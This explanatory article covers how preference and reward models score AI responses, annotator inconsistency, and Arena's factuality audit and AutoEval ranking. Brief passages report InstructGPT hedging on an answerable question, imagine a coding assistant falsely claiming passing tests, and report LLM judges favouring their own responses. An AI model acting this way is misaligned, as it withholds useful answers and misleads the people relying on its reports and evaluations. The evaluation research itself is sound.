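# Measuring how well AI outputs match human preferences: preference models, stakeholder weights and their failures

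## What a preference model is and what its score is used for

A preference model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and an AI system's response to it and returns a single number, which is higher for responses that people are more likely to choose. Developers train it on records of people choosing between responses. They can then score any number of new responses without asking people to judge them, and they use the scores to train AI systems, rank those systems and pick one answer out of several. Developers call it a reward model when they use its score as the target in training.

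A preference model is built from records of people's choices between responses. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) uses the prompt "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career" to illustrate what OpenAI's customers typed into its models. Suppose a language model writes two responses to this prompt. Response A gives five one-line suggestions, while response B explains each of its five ideas at some length. A person reads both and picks B. The developer stores the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected one, but not why the person preferred B or how strongly.

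### Why developers learn from choices

Nobody knows how to define good career advice precisely enough for a program to check for it. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that such judgements rest on tacit knowledge and fine trade-offs between aims, which people can hardly put into formal terms, although they easily recognise an acceptable answer. Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that training needs a loss function (a quantity for the computer to minimise), and that developers use preference data as a proxy because no one can write a clear loss function for human preferences.

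A rough rule is a poor substitute, because training finds whatever the rule left out. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. An engineer could reward some simple function of the robot's sensor readings, and would often get a robot that earns the reward without making the dish anyone wanted. Their alternative was to show people pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, and ask which was better. With 900 such comparisons, which took less than an hour, they taught a simulated robot to do backflips. (The authors supplied those 900 judgements themselves; for most of their other tasks they hired contractors.)

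Preference models use comparisons instead of marks out of ten mainly because people find it easier to compare reliably. Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent absolute scores. They also used simulated feedback to test whether the learning algorithm did better with comparisons. Fitting to comparisons worked much better than fitting to the true totals on robotics tasks, but neither method was consistently ahead on Atari video games.

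The other reason to build a model of the choices is to reduce how much people have to grade. Reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and reward, can require hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which is too much for people to grade in full. Christiano and colleagues collected human feedback on less than 1% of their systems' interactions and used the fitted model to score the rest.

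### The people and the quantities involved

The person who picked response B is an *annotator*, someone who records a choice between AI responses, whether for pay or as a volunteer. Each recorded choice is a *pairwise comparison*. An annotator may have no stake in the answer. A *stakeholder* is a person or group with a claim to have its preferences counted, whether or not it supplied any labels. Ouyang and colleagues list the organisation that trains the model, the customers who build products with it, those products' end users, and the wider population they may affect. In their project, about 40 contractors chose between the responses. The person who is tired of their career is a stakeholder but usually never sees the comparison.

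*Utility* is a number that represents how good a response is for one stakeholder. Nobody observes it directly, and a choice is at best evidence about it. The *policy* is the AI system under training or test, treated as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt, so the same prompt can produce different responses, some more likely than others.

An *LLM judge* is a general language model that a developer prompts to grade or compare responses in place of people. It does a similar job to a preference model but needs only written instructions, whereas the developer of a preference model must first collect choices and fit the model to them. The judge's verdicts depend on its instructions and its earlier training.

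### From choices to scores

Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two responses to the same prompt. To connect scores with choices, developers usually adopt the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-(r(A)-r(B))\big)}$$

The chance of choosing A depends only on the gap between the scores, which is the logarithm of the odds of choosing A. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo system in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

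One way to derive the formula is to assume that an annotator's impression of each response is its score plus a random error, and that the annotator picks the response with the higher total. If the errors are independent and follow a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, the result is exactly the logistic formula. Halpern and colleagues explain that other assumptions about the errors lead to other formulas and so to other training objectives.

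Fitting the model means finding scores that make the recorded choices probable. For each comparison, let y⁺ be the chosen response and y⁻ the rejected one. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the annotator actually made, summed over the dataset:

$$L = \sum \log\Big(1+\exp\big(-(r(y^+)-r(y^-))\big)\Big)$$

| Score gap r(A) − r(B) | Predicted chance that the annotator picks A | Odds | Loss if the annotator picks A | Loss if the annotator picks B |
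|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 to 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 2.7 to 1 | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 7.4 to 1 | 0.13 | 2.13 |

Confident mistakes produce the largest loss and the largest changes to the scores. Each comparison raises the chosen response's score and lowers the rejected one's, in proportion to one minus the probability the model had given to that choice. This factor is 0.12 for a correct prediction made with 88% confidence and 0.88 for a wrong one made with the same confidence. The adjustments cancel out when the predicted and recorded frequencies match. If 73 of 100 annotators choose A over B, and the model can score this pair independently of others, the loss is lowest when A's score is about 1 higher than B's.

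That gap of 1 could mean that all 100 annotators lean mildly towards A and waver, or that 73 firmly want A and 27 just as firmly want B, and the loss is the same in both cases.

The model also assumes that preferences on two pairs determine the preference on a third, because score gaps add. If annotators choose A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, the formula implies that they choose A over C 88% of the time. Real preferences may not fit this pattern and can even form a circle, with annotators choosing C over A 73% of the time. Fitting the model to such a circle still produces scores, but the loss is lowest when all three are equal, so the model wrongly predicts 50% for every pair.

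RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* traces the practice of representing preferences with one number to a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947. If a person's preferences are complete, transitive, continuous and independent of irrelevant mixtures, a single utility function can represent them. The lecture says annotators' preferences essentially don't meet these conditions, since they drift during labelling, depend on framing, can be circular and have several dimensions. A fitted score can still be useful, but it is not evidence that the conditions hold, because the procedure returns a score either way.

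Christiano and colleagues adjusted the formula to allow for human error, assuming a 10% chance that the annotator answers at random. This caps any prediction at 95%. Under the plain formula, the chance that an annotator picks the lower-scored output shrinks towards zero as the score gap grows, but people keep misreading and misclicking at some steady rate.

### Why a score has no absolute meaning

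The zero point of the scores is a convention. Adding 100 to every score leaves the gap between A and B unchanged, since (r(A) + 100) − (r(B) + 100) = r(A) − r(B), so the predicted probabilities and the loss don't change either. Scores of 3 and 2 fit the data exactly as well as scores of −40 and −41. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that responses written by their annotators averaged zero, and Christiano and colleagues rescaled theirs to a mean of zero.

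Adding a constant to the scores of all responses to one prompt does not change the Bradley–Terry model's predictions, because each comparison involves two responses to the same prompt. A 4 for a poem and a 2 for a tax answer therefore do not by themselves show that the poem is the better piece of work. A high score also does not show that a response is acceptable. If annotators saw only bad responses to a prompt, the least bad one gets the top score. Within the model, the gap between two scores determines the predicted probability that annotators will prefer the higher-scoring response. A gap of 1 gives 73%, and doubling all the scores would raise that to 88%.

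### Training a policy

The best-known use of the score is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Christiano and colleagues developed the modern form of the method in 2017 on simulated robots and Atari games. In 2022, after earlier work on summarising text, Ouyang and colleagues applied it to a broad range of written instructions.

Ouyang and colleagues began with GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had trained to predict text from the internet. They first trained it to imitate answers written by contractors, using about 13,000 prompts. Annotators then ranked four to nine responses at a time for a set of 33,000 prompts, which gave 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons per ranking, and the researchers trained a reward model on these comparisons. Finally, the fine-tuned GPT-3 responded to 31,000 prompts with no human labels, the reward model scored the responses, and a reinforcement-learning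 algorithm adjusted GPT-3 to make high-scoring responses more likely. Annotators preferred the largest resulting model, InstructGPT, to GPT-3 of the same size in 85% of comparisons.

The last stage does not chase the score alone. Leaving aside an optional term that preserves the model's general language ability, the policy π maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}\big)$$

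where x is the prompt, y the response, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the new policy has moved from the one it started as. The number β sets the price of moving. For an idealised policy that can take any form, Halpern and colleagues give the solution, which in this notation is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Any constant added to all the scores for a prompt cancels here too, so only the gaps between scores matter, and a low β magnifies them. Suppose the starting policy produces two responses equally often, and their scores differ by 1, so that annotators would split 73 to 27. At β = 1, the trained policy produces the higher-scoring response 2.7 times as often as the other, which matches the annotators' split. At β = 0.1, the ratio is about 22,000 to 1, so the policy almost never produces the response that 27%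 of annotators would prefer.

### Ranking systems and choosing among answers

To compare two finished systems, a developer gives both the same prompts, so that the arbitrary constants in the scores cancel, and scores the responses. The developer then converts each difference in score into a predicted win probability and averages the probabilities. Arena, which runs public leaderboards of AI models based on users' votes, uses this method to cast automated votes while human votes are still coming in. Developers also use the scores to rank versions of a single system. Ouyang and colleagues chose the final version of their imitation-trained model by its reward-model score. They also used the score to settle a contest between two co-authors, who had each spent an hour looking for the best introductory text to make plain GPT-3 follow instructions.

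The score can also pick an answer while the system is in use. In best-of-N sampling, the policy writes N responses to a prompt and the user receives the one with the highest score. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) tests this with 16 responses per prompt from a small open language model. The policy does not change, and only the order of the scores matters, so the top response is selected whether it leads by 0.01 or by 5. The same operation can select training data, which the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) treats as a separate application.

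As *Tiny Reward Models* (2025) points out, a large reward model used in RLHF runs only during training, so its compute is spread over all later use of the trained policy, while one used to search over candidate answers runs for every request and needs more compute as the number of candidates grows.

### What a high score leaves open

A preference model's score may not predict people's choices. Annotators compare only a tiny share of possible responses, and the model has to generalize from their choices to new prompts, responses and people. If training has since changed the kinds of responses a policy produces, the model's success on responses like those in the dataset is weaker evidence that it can predict choices between the policy's new responses.

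A score that predicts choices predicts those of particular people, who may disagree. Ouyang and colleagues report that their annotators agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and they say they are not claiming that their contractors, their customers or they themselves are the right source of preferences. When annotators disagree, a single score has to combine their preferences. Under idealised conditions, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks outputs in the same order as the Borda count, an old voting rule.

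Annotators' choices may not track what is good for people. The slides for Stanford's *Chapter 6*, from a course on learning from human preferences, stress that behaviour depends on a person's circumstances as well as on what the person knows and wants, so a tired annotator and a rested one with the same values may choose differently. The instructions annotators receive also affect their choices. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that too many factors were involved to predict the result accurately. Ouyang and colleagues thought the pumpkin would probably explode. They suspect that such hedging arose partly because they had told annotators to reward epistemic humility, and the reward model had learned to do the same.

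## What a recorded choice reveals about a person's preferences

An annotator's choice is one answer, given on one day, to a question someone else wrote. The simplest way to find out how stable that answer is over time is to ask the same person the same question again.

### Asking the same person twice

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026) examines whether people like an AI assistant to use what it has stored about them. Its 87 participants compared pairs of responses to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. The same AI model wrote both responses in a pair, once with notes about the participant and once without. Participants rated each pair on a five-point scale from one response being much better to the other being much better, with "about the same" in the middle.

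Ten participants returned after three days and judged 75 of the pairs again, without seeing their earlier answers. They chose the same response as before in 51 of the 75 pairs, or 68%. Random choices would have matched about 50% of the time.

This is a very small sample. Only ten people made the 75 comparisons, so the comparisons are not independent, and even if they were, sampling error would leave a range of roughly 57% to 78%. The researchers also picked pairs in which the notes made a large difference to the response, so the figure may not apply to ordinary annotation. A participant who switched to "about the same" the second time counts as a mismatch, even though that person did not come to prefer the other response.

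Still, the number is useful for working out what unstable choices do to a preference model. Suppose that a person has a stable preference on every pair, and that each choice independently lands on it with probability p. Two choices match if both land on the stable preference or both miss it:

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.68$$

This rearranges to (2p − 1)² = 0.36, which gives p = 0.8. (The other solution, 0.2, would mean that people usually choose the response they like less.) So a perfect predictor of everyone's stable preferences would match only 80% of single votes.

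| First judgement | Same side after three days | Agreement | Ceiling on accuracy if all pairs are equally reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 59% | 71% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 74% | 85% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68% | 80% |

By the same arithmetic, two people who have identical stable preferences, and who each choose according to those preferences 80% of the time, will agree in only 68% of comparisons. The 73% agreement among InstructGPT's annotators therefore doesn't by itself show that they had different preferences.

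The ceiling of 80% assumes that every pair is equally reliable. Suppose instead that people always repeat their choice on 36% of pairs and choose at random on the other 64%. Their repeated choices would still match 68% of the time (36% plus half of 64%), but the best possible predictor would be right only 68% of the time, because it could do no better than chance on the random choices. For any other mix of firm and wavering choices that produces 68% agreement, the ceiling is between 68% and 80%.

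How good a preference model looks depends on which account is right. Because slight preferences were so unstable, the researchers tested their own model only on pairs where participants had called one response much better. It predicted 72.8% of those choices, which they describe as approaching the retest rate of 73.9%. If the mismatches come from coin tosses, the model is close to perfect. If all pairs are equally reliable, the highest accuracy a model could reach is about 85%, and this one identifies the stable preference in only about 83% of pairs, assuming that its errors are unrelated to the participants' lapses. Asking people a third time would not settle which account is right, because both predict three identical answers on 52% of all pairs. The predictions first differ at four rounds, when the coin-toss account predicts four identical answers on 44% of pairs and the equal-reliability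 account predicts them on 41%.

### Answers with no preference behind them

Survey researchers call an answer from someone who has no real opinion a *non-attitude*. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, trace the idea to Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers to the same political questions at different times correlated only weakly. People without an opinion still answer, either to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Adding a "don't know" option can change a survey's results dramatically.

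A person has a *constructed preference* when they care about something relevant to the choice but form the judgement on the spot from whatever comes to mind. People choose differently when they read "90% survival rate" than when they read "10% mortality rate", though the facts are the same. They can also prefer A to B in a direct choice and then give B the higher mark on a numerical scale, which complicates the case for using comparisons instead of marks out of ten.

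Ghafouri and colleagues sort annotators' responses into four types and propose a different treatment for each:

| Type of response | How it arises | Sign that points to it | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The annotator has no preference but the task demands an answer | Ratings of an identical item swing widely over time | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The annotator builds a judgement from whatever is salient | Ratings change when the wording changes but the meaning does not | Improve the question and interpret the answer with caution |
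| Measurement artifact | The annotator misreads the task or the scale | Ratings contradict the content, or depend on the order of the options | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | The annotator's values or tastes produce the answer | Ratings survive changes of time, wording and order, and fit the annotator's answers to related questions | Train on it |

A researcher can test an annotator's consistency by asking for the same judgement twice under conditions that should make no difference. The researcher can repeat an item in a later session, reword it, or swap the positions of the two responses, and then count how often the annotator's answers match. Two ratings out of 100 might count as a match if they differ by at most 15 points. Another test compares an annotator's answers to different items that involve the same value.

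None of these tests detects an annotator who consistently answers a different question from the one the researcher intended. For example, one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both can be consistent, and they may disagree about the word rather than the response. To detect this, researchers have to interview annotators or statistically compare how different groups respond to individual items.

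Ghafouri and colleagues applied the taxonomy to PRISM, a dataset in which people from many countries rated AI responses. They found 44 cases in which one person gave identical responses from the same model ratings at least 15 points apart. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One annotator gave the exchange "Hello" and "Hi there! How can I help you today?" ratings of 10, 50 and 100. Another gave ratings of 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced one time and evasive the other.

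These counts are weak evidence about how common non-attitudes are. The analysis included only inconsistent cases, so the 57% classified as non-attitudes is a share of those 44 cases, not of PRISM as a whole. The researchers also classified the cases by their own reading, based partly on whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about such content. They classified all 18 inconsistencies on greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes largely for that reason, although an annotator who moved the slider carelessly would have produced the same kind of inconsistency.

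In PRISM, annotators' scores differed by 15 points or more in 136 of 683 pairs with near-identical prompts, or 20%. But annotators had seen the identical response both times in only 65 of those 136 pairs, so some of the other score differences may reflect real differences between the responses.

The second dataset, PluriHarms, gives a cleaner test of how wording affects ratings. Annotators rated how harmful requests to an AI system were, and three pairs of these requests were ones that Ghafouri and colleagues judged to be equivalent. In 71% of 281 cases, the same person's two ratings were within 15 points of each other, and in 17% they were more than 30 points apart. One annotator rated a request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's boron controls at 100 and a differently phrased request for much the same thing at 0.

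The Bradley–Terry model already allows for inconsistent choices. If a person chooses A over B on 75% of occasions, it represents this as a modest preference for A. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for constructed preferences, but they object that the same formula also assigns a score gap to patterns that come from the wording or order of the options, which a preference model should not learn.

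Errors also won't average out if they lean in one direction. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators rated requests about 13 points more harmful than the less consistent half, and removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of the link between consistency and higher ratings may be mechanical, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 will look consistent whatever they think. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether filtering annotators, or weighting them by reliability, produces a better reward model.

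### When several answers are acceptable

A person with stable, sincere views can still find a forced choice hard because both responses are fine. In the memory study, participants called the two responses "about the same" in 148 of the 821 retained judgements. Without that option, each of those judgements would have counted as a win for one response.

*Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with the date of Malaysia's independence. One answer is 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, and another is 1963, when Malaya joined Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. Someone who accepts both dates but has to pick one may pick 1957, and the record would look the same if they thought 1963 was wrong.

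The researchers studied what people accept when they don't have to choose between responses. Three AI models each responded to 107 prompts on subjects such as religion, language and work. Three randomly assigned participants, from a group of 20 Malaysians, marked each response as acceptable or not and briefly explained why. They could accept all of the responses or none. This produced 963 ratings.

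For 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two responses were each accepted by two or more of the three participants. When individual participants judged a prompt, they accepted more than one response 70% of the time. For a question about using the Malay language in a private company, all three participants accepted practical advice about office norms, and two of them also accepted a response about the tension between national identity and business practice. A rule that keeps only the most widely accepted response would discard the one about identity.

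Chua and colleagues call this loss *preference-validity compression* and argue that it can distort which responses seem to have support. Under the single-winner rule, the response labelled A won 57 prompts, B won 36 and C won 14. But a majority accepted A on 79 prompts, B on 80 and C on 73. A tie-breaking rule decided the 44 prompts that had no unique winner, so some of A's apparent lead may come from that rule.

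The 79% shows that participants often found several answers acceptable, but not that they agreed on which ones. They accepted 625 of the 963 responses, or 65%. If every rating were an independent draw with a 65% chance of acceptance, a response would win a majority of its three judges 72% of the time, and about 80% of prompts would have at least two such responses. The 79% is therefore what one would expect if participants were simply fairly generous. Their written explanations are better evidence of a shared view, but Chua and colleagues quote them only as illustrations.

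A preference model also preserves more information than the single-winner rule, because it scores every response. If annotators split evenly between two responses to a prompt, both can get the same score. But the scores don't show whether either response is acceptable, so annotators have to mark that separately, as the Malaysian participants did.

### Errors that voters do not notice

People can also choose sincerely and consistently while missing a fact that would change their choice. Checking the facts in a long response takes time, and a user who asks about an unfamiliar subject will have trouble spotting mistakes.

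In July 2026 Arena reported an audit of over 2 million factual claims that AI models had made in conversations on its site. The claims came from about 130,000 "battles" in its text arena, where a user compares the responses of two models, and about 40,000 in its arena for models with web search. Arena's automated procedure works as follows:

1. It draws a random sample of battles and splits each response into individual claims.
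2. It keeps only claims that are objective, unambiguous and possible to check on the web. "The current president of the US is 82 years old" qualifies, but "the current president is doing a good job" does not.
3. AI agents with access to web search estimate the probability that each claim is true. Arena then adjusts these probabilities using a set of claims that it had already verified.
4. The procedure averages the probabilities for each response. The response with the higher average wins the battle on factuality, and a larger gap counts as a stronger win.

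If t(A) and t(B) are the two averages, the strength of A's win is

$$s = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-(t(A)-t(B))/T\big)}$$

Arena sets the constant T so that these outcomes vary as much as human votes do. It then fits a single Bradley–Terry rating for each model to both kinds of outcome. Apart from a small penalty term, the loss is

$$L = (1-w)\,L_{\text{votes}} + w\,L_{\text{facts}}$$

where w is the weight on factuality. Arena leaves the adjustment off unless a visitor to the leaderboard turns it on, and then w is 25%.

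Arena found that 87% of the claims in the text arena were true. The models' factuality scores had only a weak positive correlation with their scores from human votes, so votes alone are a poor guide to which models make fewer false claims. As the weight on factuality rises, OpenAI's GPT models and xAI's Grok models gain or hold steady, while Anthropic's Claude models and Google's Gemini models lose ground or hold steady.

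The correlation is between the scores of whole models, so it doesn't show how often a voter picked the less accurate of two responses. Nor does it show why. Some voters may have missed the errors, while others may have noticed a small mistake and still preferred the more useful answer. (Voters may also favour a response for agreeing with them, which is a separate problem.)

The fact-checking also has limits. Arena's help page *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) calls the verification "very pedantic" and says it may not match what is most useful to people. Averaging is part of the reason. Suppose one response makes 20 claims, of which 18 are true, and another makes two, both true. With perfect fact-checking, the averages are 0.9 and 1.0, so the shorter response scores higher, although the longer one contains nine times as many true claims. Averaging also gives a wrong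 date in an aside the same weight as a wrong dose of a medicine.

A response with no checkable claims ties with one whose claims are true on the whole, and beats one whose claims are false on the whole. Arena relies on human votes to penalize models that avoid saying anything, so it doesn't rank on factuality alone. It chose 25% based on a judgement about balance and didn't measure how much users care about accuracy.

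The checker also misses false claims that can't be checked against a website. If a coding assistant writes that it ran all the tests and they passed, only a record of its actions can show whether that is true. For claims the checker does cover, the result depends on the quality of the sources it finds and of the verified claims Arena used to adjust the probabilities. Arena published no error rate for the checker with its announcement, so outsiders can't tell how much of the gap between two models comes from the checker's mistakes.

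### Preferences as evidence of values

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that an annotator's choices would poorly represent what the person values even if those choices were stable, well informed and free of ties. They call preference a "thin" concept because it only ranks one option above another and leaves out the reasons.

The reasons behind a choice matter when the model has to predict a new one. The person who chose the longer list of ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career may have valued its practical detail or its encouraging tone. The record is the same either way, but the two reasons would lead to opposite choices between a detailed, cold response and a vague, warm one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that a system needs to learn how people construct their preferences from their values in order to extend those preferences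 in ways they would endorse.

They also doubt that a complete ranking always exists. Their example is a person who must choose between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. The person may be unable to say that either option is better or that the two are equally good. Giving each option a single score can't represent this, because one score must be higher than the other or the two must be equal.

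People's preferences change as they learn and reflect, and adapt to what is available, including in oppressive conditions. Satisfying someone's current preferences may therefore not serve them well. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems follow standards suited to their role, such as the ideal of a good assistant, and that the people affected negotiate those standards.

The best defense of preference data is that it still has a narrower use even if most of this criticism is right. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves point out that annotators usually judge how well a response meets a standard such as helpfulness or truthfulness, rather than report what they want for their own lives. The annotators' choices "merely serve as data" from which a machine can learn an approximation of that standard.

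This reply allows that a choice can be mistaken. Arena's factuality adjustment can correct for something voters tend to miss if votes are evidence of quality, but it can only make the ranking worse if votes define quality. A developer who treats choices as evidence also has a reason to discard a choice made by coin toss or reword a confusing question.

Choices can also be good evidence for one question and bad evidence for another. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine a developer who asks users whether they would enjoy a language model that can generate copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. Their answers are good evidence that they would enjoy the model, but weak evidence about whether the developer should build it, which also depends on the copyright holders' claims.

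The reply doesn't address the objection about options that people cannot rank. If someone has no ranking of poverty against political freedom, a choice they are made to record isn't evidence of one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept a single score for narrow tasks such as planning a trip, where people are usually willing to trade time against comfort. They object to using one for a general assistant that helps a person with many parts of life over a long period.

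## Training a preference model and testing its predictions

A developer can check whether a preference model predicts people's choices, even if those choices are poor evidence of what people value. The developer can test its predictions of single comparisons, or of how a set of AI systems ranks after thousands of comparisons. A model that mispredicts a third of single votes can still rank twenty systems in nearly the right order. Arena's AutoEval, a service that the company launched in July 2026 to rate new AI systems before people have voted on them, depends on this.

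### From votes to an automatic rating

Arena trains the preference model behind AutoEval on millions of pairwise comparisons by visitors to its site. An LLM judge that reads two responses side by side may lean towards whichever comes first, but this model can't, because it scores each response separately. To rate a new system, Arena goes through four steps:

1. It draws real prompts from live voting, each with the pair of responses that visitors saw.
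2. It has the new system respond to the same prompt, and puts this response in place of one of the two.
3. The preference model scores both responses, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns the score gap into a vote.
4. Arena combines these votes with the human votes on all the other systems and computes the ratings by its usual method.

The votes in step 3 are "soft". If the score gap implies a 73% chance that people would choose the new system's response, the system receives 0.73 of a win. Suppose its chance is 55% on each of two prompts and 20% on a third. If Arena counted only the more likely winner, the system would win two of the three comparisons. With soft votes it gets 1.3 wins, or 43%.

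Because of step 4, human votes keep the existing systems' ratings stable, and mistakes by the preference model mainly affect the newcomer. Every comparison involving the newcomer comes from the preference model, so mistakes about the newcomer go uncorrected until people have voted on it. Arena labels the early ratings "AutoEval" and updates them when enough human votes arrive.

The reliability of soft votes depends on the model's *calibration*, which is how closely its predicted probabilities match how often people choose each output. If the model gives the predicted winner a 73% chance in each of a large group of comparisons, people should choose that winner in about 73% of them. If they do so in only 60%, the model is overconfident and AutoEval will exaggerate the newcomer's wins and losses. *Accuracy*, the share of votes whose winner the model predicts correctly, doesn't reveal overconfidence.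 For example, doubling every score makes the model more confident but doesn't change the predicted winners, so accuracy stays the same.

The Brier score does reflect the difference. It is the average squared distance between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the predicted winner won and 0 if it lost, so lower is better. Where people split 73 to 27, the expected Brier score is 0.20 for predicting 73% and 0.22 for predicting 88%.

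Arena lists calibration and ties among the difficulties of training. Ties are ambiguous because a voter may call one when both responses are good or when both are bad. Voters' tastes also change, so Arena trains on old votes for breadth and on recent votes to follow the changes. As AI systems improve, obvious failures become rarer, so the preference model has to detect smaller differences.

### How well AutoEval predicts the leaderboard

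To test AutoEval, Arena trained a preference model on data up to the end of April 2026 and used it to rate systems released after that date. Arena then compared the automatic ratings with those from human votes. The results below are Arena's own figures.

| Measure | What it compares | Arena's result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on single votes | The predicted winner with the voter's choice | 8–10% more accurate than LLM judges; no absolute figure |
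| Calibration | Predicted probabilities with the shares of people who chose each response | No figure |
| Rank correlation | The order of systems under automatic and human votes (1 means the same order, 0 no relation) | Above 0.98 |
| Accuracy on pairs of systems | The system that AutoEval rates higher with the one that people rate higher | Above 90% for gaps of more than 10 points, 100% for more than 15 |

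Testing on later systems was sound, because a preference model might do well on familiar systems just by learning what their responses look like. The gaps in the last row are small. On the chess scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, a 10-point lead means people choose the higher-rated system's response 51.4% of the time.

The rank correlation sounds stricter than it is. Arena doesn't say which formula it used, but the most common one is Spearman's:

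$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here n is the number of systems and d is the difference between a system's two ranks. If AutoEval ranked 40 systems but swapped first with second, third with fourth, and so on down the list, every system would be one place off and ρ would still be 0.996. A correlation above 0.98 therefore shows that AutoEval can tell strong systems from weak ones, but hardly tests whether it can order systems of similar quality. The accuracy by size of gap is more informative.

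The advantage over LLM judges is harder to interpret. Arena compared its model with GPT-5 and two versions of Gemini 3, which were no longer the newest systems by July 2026. Its model had learned from votes on the same site, while the judges had only their general training and instructions. "8–10% more accurately" could also mean either a relative increase or a difference in percentage points. If a judge predicts 65% of votes correctly, the preference model predicts 70% to 72% on the first reading and 73% to 75% on the second. Either result would be respectable, since people's choices may be unstable enough to limit even a perfect predictor to about 80%.

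### How weak predictions add up to a good ranking

Suppose that people prefer system A's response to system B's in 60% of comparisons. A preference model predicts each vote with 70% accuracy, and its mistakes have nothing to do with which system wrote which response. It gives A the win in 70% of the comparisons that A really won and in 30% of those that B won:

$$0.6 \times 0.7 + 0.4 \times 0.3 = 0.54$$

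The model makes A's lead look smaller but leaves A in front. With 5,000 votes the standard error is about 0.7 percentage points, so a measured rate of 54% is more than five standard errors above 50%. In general, if A's true win rate is w and the model's accuracy is a, the measured rate is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + (2a-1)\left(w-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

A preference model with 70% accuracy shrinks every lead to 40% of its true size, so a developer needs about six times as many votes (1 divided by 0.4²) to detect the lead with the same confidence. At the usual 95% confidence level, separating two systems that are 10 points apart takes about 4,600 human votes, or about 29,000 votes from the model, which can produce them in an afternoon.

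Results from Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) fit this account. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, they collected 16,038 human votes on 20 AI systems and had LLM judges and reward models predict them. The best predictors were right on only 66% to 69% of the votes, excluding ties, yet their rankings of the 20 systems had Spearman correlations of 0.93 to 0.97 with the human ranking.

More accurate predictors didn't always produce better rankings, though. With one set of judging instructions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet predicted 67.3% of votes and its ranking had a correlation of 0.97. With another set, it predicted 65.3% and the correlation fell to 0.85. An early version of Gemini 1.5 Pro predicted only 62.6% of votes, but its ranking had a correlation of 0.94. This pattern would be expected if mistakes cancel out for some predictors but not for others.

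### Mistakes that favour one style

The calculation above fails when the mistakes depend on who wrote the response. Suppose now that people prefer B in 60% of comparisons, but A writes in a style that the preference model scores too highly. The model recognises 85% of A's wins and only 60% of B's. Its accuracy is still 70%:

$$0.4 \times 0.85 + 0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.70$$

But the share of comparisons that it awards to A is

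$$0.4 \times 0.85 + 0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.58$$

The worse system comes out ahead with 58%, and collecting 5,000 votes, or five million, only makes the wrong result look more certain.

Style has this kind of effect on LLM judges. Soumik's *Judging the Judges* tested five judges from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta on pairs of responses built to isolate one feature at a time. Most of the judges favoured responses with headings, bullet points and other formatting over plain prose. The measured style bias ranged from 0.10 to 0.76, while the bias towards a response's position in the pair was at most 0.04. Llama and two Gemini models leaned towards longer responses, Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards shorter ones, and GPT-4o was close to neutral. These judges have since been superseded, so the numbers are a poor guide to current ones.

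Developers often deal with position bias by showing each pair in both orders and averaging the results. The effect of style is harder to remove because a system's style stays much the same from prompt to prompt. It is also hard to tell how much of this effect is an error, since human voters may like formatting too. A preference model that reproduces their taste is predicting their votes correctly, and it is wrong only where it gives formatting more or less weight than the voters do.

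AutoEval's results suggest that such mistakes were small for the systems released in the months after April 2026. The results are weaker evidence about a future system that writes in a way no earlier voter has seen.

### Judges that grade their own responses

An LLM judge may have written one of the two responses itself. Arena reported in September 2026 that LLM judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than humans do. At that rate, if people chose a system's responses in 40% of comparisons, a judge running on that system would choose them in 68%, reversing the result.

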